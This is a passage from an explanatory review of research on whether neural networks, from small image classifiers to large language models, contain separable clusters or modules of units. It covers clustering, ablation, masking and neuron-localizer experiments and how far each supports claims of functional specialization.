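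Because so many links differ from chance, Wang keeps only those that are exceptional among pairs the same number of layers apart. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. The Louvain algorithm, which moves heads between groups as long as doing so increases the number of links inside groups relative to chance, then finds five communities. Each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, and ten runs from different random starts agree closely.

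One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test whether this grouping is meaningful, Wang froze the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages and gave the model random text that repeats itself. The advantage that GPT-2 normally gains from the repetition fell by 94.7 per cent. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically reduced the advantage by 1.9 per cent, and freezing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8 per cent. The community therefore includes other heads that matter for copying, which researchers had missed when they examined heads one at a time.

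This is better evidence for a meaningful cluster than any n-cut, because it connects a boundary drawn from weights to a change in behaviour. But it covers only one community, which Wang chose because its function was already known, so the experiment can't show that the other four have functions of their own. In the larger models that Wang tested, the corresponding community isn't always small and can contain more than half of the heads in a layer.

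## Do clusters in small networks do separate jobs?

A cluster of strongly connected units helps interpretation only if it also does a distinct job. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups tested whether clusters do this in image classifiers and in networks trained on toy tasks. The exact figures have little bearing on today's models, but the experiments showed several ways a group of units can look specialized when it isn't.

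### Clusters compared with random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues followed up their n-cut measurements of clusterability by switching clusters off. They divided several image classifiers into clusters using two kinds of graph. One used the sizes of the weights, as before. The other joined two neurons more strongly the more closely their activations tracked each other over a set of images. Spectral clustering produced 16 clusters per network, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. Since a cluster can run through layers that represent very different things, they cut each one at the layer boundaries and tested the pieces separately. As controls for each piece, they drew 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

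They ran three main tests on every group:

- Remove the group and record how far accuracy falls.
- Compare the fall across classes. If removal ruins "cat" and spares "truck", the gap between the largest and smallest fall is wide.
- Generate an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If the neurons detect related things, one image should be able to excite them all.

To combine the results for a network, Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster against its 19 controls and turned the rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1 that is low if the cluster beats most of its controls. The Fisher statistic is the average of $-\ln p$ over the clusters. It would be about 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. A cluster that beats all 19 controls contributes about 3.7, and one that loses to all 19 contributes almost nothing. A network in which half the clusters beat all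 their controls and half lost to all of them would score about 1.9, nearly twice the chance level. A high score means that some clusters stand out, but the typical cluster may not.

They therefore also report an effect measure for the typical cluster, where 1 means the same as a random group and 1.05 means roughly 10 per cent more. The table gives results for clusters drawn from the weights of the whole network.

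| Network | Fisher statistic, fall in accuracy | Effect, fall in accuracy | Effect, gap between classes | Effect, excitation by one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

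Every network had some unusually important clusters, but in three of the five, removing a typical cluster did less damage than removing random neurons. In every network, whichever graph the clusters came from, the damage varied less between classes when a cluster was removed than when a random group was. This was true even in VGG-16, where removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group.

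The image test gave Hod and colleagues their most consistent positive results. The largest effects were in the CIFAR-10 network's activity-based clusters, which one image could excite about twice as strongly as random groups. However, the method had grouped those neurons because their activations were correlated, so an image that excites one is likely to excite the others. Weight-based clusters don't have this problem, and their effects ranged from 0.87 to 1.10.

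This is weak evidence for the claims about removal and response, but it isn't strong evidence against them, because image classes are not separate sub-tasks. A group of neurons that detects fur would help the network recognize cats, dogs and horses, so removing it would lower accuracy on all three. A better test needs a network whose sub-tasks the experimenter knows.

### Two adders where one would do

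In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched such networks for modules made of individual weights instead of whole units. They reasoned that a unit can simply pass signals along, so two computations can share it even though they use different weights.

Their method freezes the trained network and gives each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$ that is either 0 or 1, so that the network runs on $w_i b_i$. A learned number $l_i$ sets the probability that the switch is on, $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. Training then adjusts only these numbers, on examples of a single sub-task, to minimise

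$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sub-task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so a weight tends to survive only if the sub-task needs it. Running the sub-network of surviving weights tests the claim about working alone. Inverting the switches removes those weights and leaves the rest, and this ablation tests the claim about removal.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input specifying the operation. The network specialized to a fair degree. The weights for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. When a feed-forward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

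The next experiment tested whether networks reuse an operation they have learned. A network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition twice, although it would have been more efficient to learn it once and send both pairs through it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a feed-forward network and for an LSTM, a recurrent network that can process the pairs one after the other. Guessing would give about 1 per cent.

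| Weights in use | Feed-forward, $a+b$ | Feed-forward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those found for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Only those found for $c+d$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The search is unlikely to have produced this result. Fitting a mask to $a+b$ could in principle assemble an adder that the network never used, but it could not have trained the leftover weights to compute $c+d$.

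In the LSTM, two parts that do the same job show an almost perfect double dissociation. A double dissociation is evidence that two abilities use separate weights, but it does not show whether the parts differ in function. In these experiments, weight sharing between two tasks depended more on having the same inputs and outputs than on being the same operation.

Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse when a network learned several versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. Only the first layer needs to change between versions, because it can unscramble the pixels for the later layers. The network still used mostly new weights for each version until it ran out of free ones. It did reuse old weights in later layers when the researchers deliberately favoured them, so the architecture can express a solution that shares weights. They suggest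 that reuse requires routing, which means bringing different data to the same part of the network in the same format and then sending the results to different places. An ordinary network has to use the same weights to route data and to transform it.

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks learn general rules. The SCAN dataset contains commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of command, then fitted masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. The surviving weights did poorly on combinations with "jump", although the subset contained every rule needed. They infer that the networks had stored particular combinations. But a mask removes any weights its examples don't require, and those could include the connections between "jump" and a general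 rule for "twice".

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that mattered mainly for a single class. Removing the ones for "airplane" made the network mistake airplanes for birds and ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no class-specific clusters. Both results can be true, because Csordás and colleagues used the class labels to search for exclusive weights, and those weights need not be strongly connected to each other or sit on the same neurons.

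### Separate steps within one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, objected that the SCAN experiment never looked for a sub-network for "twice" itself. They used masks to look for sub-networks that perform the individual steps, or sub-routines, of a larger task.

In an image task from Lepori and colleagues, a network sees four pictures, each with two shapes, and must pick the odd one out. In three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by matching the whole picture against a stored template. To tell these apart, they fitted a mask that picks out a sub-network for one step, say "inside", and used two sets of test puzzles. In one set, the odd picture fails only on "inside", and in the other only on "touching". If the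 steps are separable, the "inside" sub-network should do well on the first set and badly on the second. With that sub-network removed, the rest of the network should do the reverse.

They ran this test on ResNet50, an image classifier, with three pairs of steps drawn from "inside", "touching" and "number". They also ran it on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, where the odd one out might be a sentence with a singular subject and a plural verb. The accuracy differences were mostly in the predicted direction, but their sizes varied widely. In the networks trained on "number" and "touching", for example, "touching" had a small sub-network that could be removed, while "number" seemed to be spread more widely.

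A search over so many switches is itself a form of training, so it might build a sub-network that the original network never used. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by repeating the procedure on networks with random weights. For three of the six sub-routines tested in ResNet50, including "number", the trained networks' results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. They did differ significantly for the other three and for every sub-routine tested in BERT-Small. Starting from a pretrained BERT-Small instead of training from scratch made the separation more reliable on every language task, but pretraining had no clear benefit on images.

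The positive results are consistent with the finding of two adders. Lepori and colleagues showed that different steps of one task can use separate weights, and Csordás and colleagues showed that the same step can use separate weights in two places. Neither group found a trained network that learned an operation once and reused it wherever it was needed. Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether one network would use the same "touching" weights in two different tasks.

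### What drives a unit and what it affects

Masks require the experimenter to name the sub-task in advance. The alternative is to group units that behave alike, but the groups depend on whether we compare the units' inputs or their outputs. In a digit classifier, one neuron might respond to a loop at the top and raise the score for 9, while a second responds to the same loop and raises the score for 8. A third might respond to a loop at the bottom and also raise the score for 8. Grouping by input would put the first two together, while grouping by output would put the second and third together.

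*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared the two approaches in 249 small MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. It uses "upstream" for measures of what drives a unit and "downstream" for measures of what the unit affects. One upstream measure is the covariance of two units' activations over many images. One downstream measure is the average of $\partial^2 L / \partial h_i \partial h_j$, ignoring its sign, which is large when the effect of unit $i$ on the loss $L$ depends on the activity $h_j$ of unit $j$. The paper used four measures in all, each with and without normalization.

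They then divided each layer into groups using the modularity score $Q$, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced to find communities in networks of any kind. For a division into $k$ groups,

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( e_i - a_i^2 \right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of all connection weight that lies inside group $i$, and $a_i$ is the group's share of the total volume. If connections joined units at random, in proportion to their degrees, a share $a_i^2$ would fall inside the group. $Q$ is therefore the share of weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. In the four-neuron network of the previous section, each of the two groups contains 3/8 of the weight and half of the volume, so $Q = 2(3/8 - 1/4) = 0.25$. Putting all four neurons in one group gives $Q = 0$. Unlike the n-cut, $Q$ doesn't require fixing the number of groups beforehand, because one can search for the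 division with the highest score. Lange and colleagues applied $Q$ to the similarities between units in a layer instead of the weights.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two groups. This may help explain the weak removal results for Hod and colleagues' activity-based clusters, since those clusters group neurons by an upstream measure, while removal tests a downstream effect.

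Lange and colleagues had also predicted that dropout would lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units. Instead, dropout raised $Q$ more than any other regularization they tried, while the number of groups barely changed. They concluded that dropout makes the units within a group near-copies, perhaps so that the others can compensate when one is off. They suggest that this could also explain why dropout made the weights of image classifiers more clusterable. If so, some of the clearest clusters in those networks reflect redundancy more than a division of labour.

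### Later experiments on small networks

Later work has confirmed that structure is a poor guide to function. Béna and Goodman, whose pairs of modules specialized only weakly, also measured structure with $Q$. If a proportion $p$ of the possible connections between the two modules exist, then

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

A score of 0.4 thus corresponds to a $p$ of about 11 per cent. The three measures of specialization were reading a digit's identity from a module's activity, ablation, and correlating activity across inputs. All three rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum, so in this setting the evidence from responses agreed with the evidence from ablation.

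Saha and colleagues revised the negative results for whole units by allowing modules to be directions in activation space. In the image model Swin-Base, they looked for one part that represents a picture's content and another that represents its artistic style. When each part had to consist of whole units, a picture's nearest neighbours in the "style" part shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" part. When a general linear map could define the parts, the ratio was 16. ResNets were the main exception, with weak style retrieval under every kind of division. These figures, again, measure only what the parts respond to.

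The result on reuse has also changed somewhat. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two inputs, with a penalty on the size of the weights. For each function, they kept only the weights that affected it most, at most a quarter of each layer, and removed the rest. The sub-networks still computed their own function well and did worse on the others. Their worse performance on the others is less informative than it looks, because each function has its own output units. Weights that lead to the other outputs can't affect the chosen one, so the procedure always removes them.

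Their measurements inside the network are better evidence of specialization. They scored how much the influence of the selected weights was concentrated on single functions. A moderately strong penalty raised the median score in the last hidden layer from 0.28 to 0.88, but the functions still largely shared the first hidden layer.

Shi and colleagues then computed $a(a+b)$ by combining parts that the network had learned for other functions. In one method, they fed the output of the addition sub-network, together with $a$, into the multiplication sub-network. In the other, they added the outputs for $a^2$ and $ab$. Neither method required retraining, and under the two strongest penalties in this comparison, both were at least as accurate as the full network on $a(a+b)$. The parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers chose how to combine them and converted each intermediate result into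 a valid input for the next part. According to Csordás and colleagues, this routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

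## Do language models contain separate groups of neurons for separate abilities?

A language model uses the same layers for grammar, arithmetic and guessing how people feel, which makes it a harder case than the small networks of the last section. Several research groups have used methods from neuroscience to look for specialized groups of units in these models, because the human brain has specialized areas. People with damage only in the language areas have severe trouble with language but can often still calculate, reason and work out what others believe. Most of the evidence in this section, all of it from dense models, concerns whether a group of units responds to one kind of input and whether removing it harms only one ability.

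### A language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the procedure neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas with a brain scanner. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and ranked its units by how reliably they were more active for the sentences. A unit here is a single number in the hidden state after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,311 units.

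They then switched off the top units in ten models and, as a control, three random sets of the same size drawn from the remaining units. Removing the top 0.125 per cent of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while random removals had little effect. With the top 1 per cent removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with a random 1 per cent removed, it still wrote that the fox jumped over the lazy dog.

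The experiment shows that these units matter for language, but not that they form a language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails at every task given in words. In people, by contrast, a brain injury can impair language and leave arithmetic intact.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest that the damage may also be explained by the procedure happening to select outlier units. A few units in language models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero would ruin the output even if they had nothing to do with language.

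The objection is plausible but unproven. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test, which divides the difference between a unit's average values for sentences and for non-words by how much those values vary. Multiplying a unit's values by 20 wouldn't change its rank, so an outlier would have to distinguish sentences from non-words reliably to be selected. But a small random set would seldom contain many outliers, so the random control can't rule out the objection. A control set of units with equally large values could rule it out.

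AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units less often for other abilities. For demanding thought, they compared unit activity on hard and easy arithmetic, and found specialized units in three of ten models. For theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others believe and want, they compared activity on ten stories about a false belief with activity on ten about an outdated photograph or map, and found specialized units in four of the models.

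A follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. On none of six benchmarks did removing the top 1 per cent of units do significantly more harm than removing random units. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing units chosen for arithmetic also harmed theory of mind more than removing units chosen for theory of mind. In these tests, a unit's activity during a task was a poor guide to whether removing it would harm performance on that task. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their contrasts were too narrow, since the arithmetic one used only addition and subtraction.

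### Groups for grammar and for single languages

Results have been more consistent for narrower abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for the units in seven models that responded most to each of 67 English constructions. They found the same units across different sentences with the same construction, and removing those units worsened the models' grammar. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, shared units.

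Such groups seem to depend more on sentence structure than on vocabulary. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary grammar, in which words form nested phrases, with invented grammars whose rules depend only on word order. Removing the 1 per cent of neurons most important for ordinary English grammar also lowered accuracy on sentences made of nonsense words, more so when they followed nested grammar than when they followed word-order rules. Removing the neurons chosen for the invented grammars had a less selective effect.

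*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the neurons that mattered most for adjectives in Llama-3 changed the part of speech in 59 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22 and 5 per cent. These results show that the neurons are important for parts of speech, but showing that they are selective for that ability would require a comparison with another one.

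The groups researchers find can also depend on how they choose neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for neurons specific to English and to Chinese in 17 models. With a score that multiplies a neuron's activity by its effect on the loss, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the English neurons were not reliably selective. When the researchers ranked neurons by activity alone, in nine models, the English neurons were selective in seven, but the Chinese neurons were not selective in two. Both methods supported only the weak claim that most models have some language-specific structure.

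A language model can have parameters specific to one language as well as a shared core that every language needs. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers measured how well a model's activity predicts the brain activity of people listening to or reading the same language. Removing about 1 per cent of the parameters, chosen from the shared core, made the predictions much less accurate in nearly all models. Removing language-specific parameters reduced accuracy less and more selectively. Removing English-specific parameters affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and removing French-specific parameters affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

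### Four domains in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, makes the broadest case for separate groups of neurons. It tests six models on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. The models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the best current systems, but they solve most of the tasks.

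Every problem comes in two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, the correct verb is "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". A social problem asks how Ali feels after winning a competition in one version and after losing it in the other. Han and colleagues kept only the problems that a model solved in both versions. They used a task only if the model solved both versions of at least 60 per cent of the task's problems, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

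They then scored every feed-forward neuron with a method called attribution patching:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version, and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is how much a small change in that activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with an activity of 5 on both versions scores 0, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

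For each task, Han and colleagues took the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone mostly recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

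The overlap inside a domain is smaller than the word "module" suggests. Two sets of 1,311 neurons with an overlap of 12.9 per cent share about 300 neurons, or 23 per cent of each set. With an overlap of 3.0 per cent, they share about 76, or 6 per cent. Each domain is therefore a collection of partly overlapping groups, and most of the top neurons for one task are not top neurons for another task in the same domain.

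Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons of each of the 46 tasks and tested the model on the other 45, which gives 2,070 pairs. They used counterfactual ablation, replacing the neurons' values with those from the other version of each test problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. Of the 580 same-domain pairs, 380 are pairs of formal tasks, so the first average mainly describes formal reasoning. It would be about 19 points if each domain had equal weight.

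The domains differ a good deal. The table gives losses in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Physical reasoning is only about four times as sensitive to ablation of its own neurons as to ablation of the neurons for other abilities. Social reasoning tasks shared neurons to a statistically significant degree, but the differences in the effects of ablation were not significant.

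Neurons for all four domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the groups don't occupy separate regions of the model. Only the language neurons also appear in large numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the sentence and later neurons reason about the result.

A simpler explanation of the early language neurons may be that Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. In some of the language tasks, that token is the word that differs between the two versions, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so even a neuron in the first layer can react to the change. In a physics problem, the changed words come earlier and are followed by a prompt for the answer, so attention has to carry the difference to the last position before any neuron there can react. Early neurons for physics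 might exist at other positions, which Han and colleagues didn't score.

### What the ablations leave untouched

The result is more convincing because Han and colleagues never tested a task by deleting its own neurons, which would have guaranteed some damage. They report no random deletions, but deleting the neurons of other domains is arguably a better control, since those neurons are equal in number and important for something. The result also held in each of the six models.

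The tests within a domain partly overlap, however. Addition in digits and addition in words count as separate tasks, as do noun agreement with and without an adjective in between. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the distinction between singular and plural. A group of neurons that distinguishes "boy" from "boys" would contribute to all five but have little effect on a physics problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that different types of agreement share units fits this narrower interpretation.

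Tasks in the same domain may also share neurons because they have the same kind of answer. Every arithmetic task ends in a number, so neurons that choose among numbers at the last step would matter for all of them, whatever the calculation. Han and colleagues checked whether similarity between the prompts could explain the grouping. The best of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning recovered the domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons, and neuron overlap still followed the domains after they controlled for each measure. These checks did not test whether the kind of answer could explain the grouping.

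The same analysis found little grouping outside language in GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters that does well on the language tasks and fails the others. The datasets alone therefore don't create the pattern. But GPT-2 small mostly ranks the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so the analysis can't find neurons that switch the model between answers. This means the control can't distinguish neurons that reason from neurons that select an answer. The formal reasoning domain also includes code tasks whose answers are words such as "apple" or "open", which is some evidence that the grouping isn't purely an effect of numbers.

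The results also depend on how many neurons one removes. This table shows the results for larger and smaller groups. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B. The chance figures are the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Overlap by chance | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
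|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When each task's set contains 5 per cent of the neurons, the damage to other domains is already more than a third of the damage within the same domain. At every set size, tasks from different domains share far more neurons than random sets would. Some of this excess arises because important neurons are concentrated in certain layers, but the overlap is hard to reconcile with fully separate groups.

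Most of the model belongs to no group. Each of the 46 task sets contains 0.1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, so together they cover at most 4.6 per cent, and they include no attention heads. Some of the remaining neurons may be inactive on these tasks, while others may be needed for every task.

The method can't show which is true, because it measures only differences between two versions of a problem. For example, the two versions of one physics problem are whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack and which of them is harder to stack. Both require the model to process English, recall the shapes of bottles and bricks, and keep track of the two objects. A neuron that does any of this in the same way for both versions scores 0, like the neuron with an activity of 5 in the example above. The ablation doesn't change such a neuron either, because the value swapped in from the other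 version is the same. So abilities could use separate groups of neurons at the last step and still share almost all the neurons before it.

This also explains why AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing language units disables everything, while Han and colleagues found that removing language neurons disables only language. The first group removed units that respond to sentences in general, whereas the second mostly disturbed neurons involved in choosing between grammatical forms. Han and colleagues did try one rougher test, in which they set the top 5 per cent of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero and asked only one question, about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Removing the physics neurons had the opposite effect.

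Setting neurons to zero or to their average also disturbs whatever they do on both versions of a problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, using average values instead of misleading ones reduced the performance loss in other language tasks from 19.6 points to 6.2, and in other physics tasks from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses in other domains stayed under 1 point in both cases. The effect is still selective, but much of its original size comes from the misleading values.

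### A division of every neuron

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach and assign every neuron to a module. They start from a table of activity with one row per neuron and one column per text sample. Their algorithm sorts neurons and samples into modules at the same time, without domains chosen beforehand. Each module pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of samples $S_k$ on which those neurons are unusually active, and each neuron and each sample belongs to exactly one module.

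A good division should have high activity inside the modules, but that alone would favour one huge module and many tiny ones. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the product of two quantities, the average activity inside modules, $\xi$, and a balance score, $B$:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on sample $j$, and $K$ is the number of modules. Suppose four neurons and four samples are divided into two modules. If each module has two neurons and two samples, $B$ is 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one module has three neurons and three samples and the other has one of each, $B$ is 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8, so the uneven division scores higher only if its average activity is more than twice as high.

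The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Make a first division with a standard method such as k-means.
2. Take the neurons one at a time and move each to the module that gives the highest total score.
3. Do the same for the samples.
4. Repeat until a full round moves nothing.

The researchers ran the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. They named each module from summaries of the samples that activated it most. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the ten modules included "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With 20 modules, programming split into parts that included "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming", and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. With five modules, the neurons for information retrieval were mainly in lower layers, and those for mathematics and code were mainly in deeper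 ones.

The modules carry information about topics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of each of ten modules identified the category of a new sample 75 per cent of the time. With groups from ordinary k-means, accuracy was 71 per cent, so the exact boundaries matter little for this test.

The algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one module, so the clean separation is not a discovery about the model. Yu and colleagues also rescale each neuron's activity so that all neurons vary equally. A neuron with an activity of 10 on code and 0 on poetry then looks the same as one with 10.1 on code and 9.9 on poetry. The second neuron is active on both, but the algorithm assigns it to code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the single assignment is a simplification meant to capture a neuron's main function, and suggest looking for further functions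 afterwards.

Their main experiments measured clustering quality, classified samples and mapped activity, which gives evidence about what the neurons respond to. Because these experiments didn't intervene on the neurons, they don't show whether removing the programming module would stop the model from programming, or what else it would stop the model from doing. Jamaa and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the answer.

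### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

Ablation reveals which units a task needs, but one can ruin a task by removing a small part of what it uses. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which have to be sufficient as well: a circuit is a small subset of the model's connections that still produces the behaviour when everything outside it receives misleading input. They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves as

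$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the full model's preference for the right answer, $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when the whole input is misleading, and $m_C$ is the preference with only the circuit intact. If those are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, then $F$ is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The five functional tasks included recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits were small, averaging from 0.7 per cent of the connections for verb agreement to 3 per cent for remembering the colours of objects.

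The formal (grammar) circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the functional circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. If these models had a language network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest. All three medians are also well above the 0.01 or so expected for two random circuits with 2 per cent of the connections each.

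Differences in method may explain why this result appears to conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who found ten times as much overlap inside language as between language and other domains. Hanna and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single part. Their method can miss a division among neurons, because two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer can share all the connections to and from it. They also used smaller models and more varied formal tasks than Han and colleagues, whose test items mostly depend on singular and plural.

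Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did other formal tasks better than functional ones, and functional circuits did other functional tasks better than formal ones. Of these studies, this comes closest to testing whether a group can work alone, and the results favour a division that the overlap scores barely show. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a model has several routes to the same answer. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could then find a different route for each of two tasks, even when either route would work for both, and low overlap between the circuits would be weak evidence of how separate the abilities are.

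## Under what conditions do modules appear on their own?

Ordinary training produces weak clusters in image classifiers and partly overlapping groups of neurons in language models. Biologists had already faced a similar puzzle, because living things have evolved many modules, but computer simulations that evolve networks for performance alone usually produce non-modular ones. They looked for an extra pressure that could explain the difference, and machine-learning researchers have since tested several candidates. Most of these experiments use tiny networks, so they can show that a pressure can produce modules, but not how strongly it acts in a large model.

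### Changing goals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but are always built from the same sub-problems. They simulated evolution by having a computer copy the better networks in each generation, with random mutations. In one of their tasks, a network receives eight pixels, four on each side, and certain patterns in each half count as an "object". The goal is to report either whether both halves contain an object or whether at least one does.

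Suppose a network has one unit for each half of the image, which outputs 1 if it detects an object and −1 if it doesn't. An output unit adds the two numbers and a bias, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. With a bias of −1, it outputs yes only when both halves contain an object, and with a bias of 0, one object is enough. A single small mutation can therefore switch the network from one goal to the other, while a network that mixes pixels from both halves may have to change many weights. If the goal changes often, the modular networks recover first and leave more copies. Under a fixed goal, modularity doesn't give this advantage, and the networks in the simulations stayed non-modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

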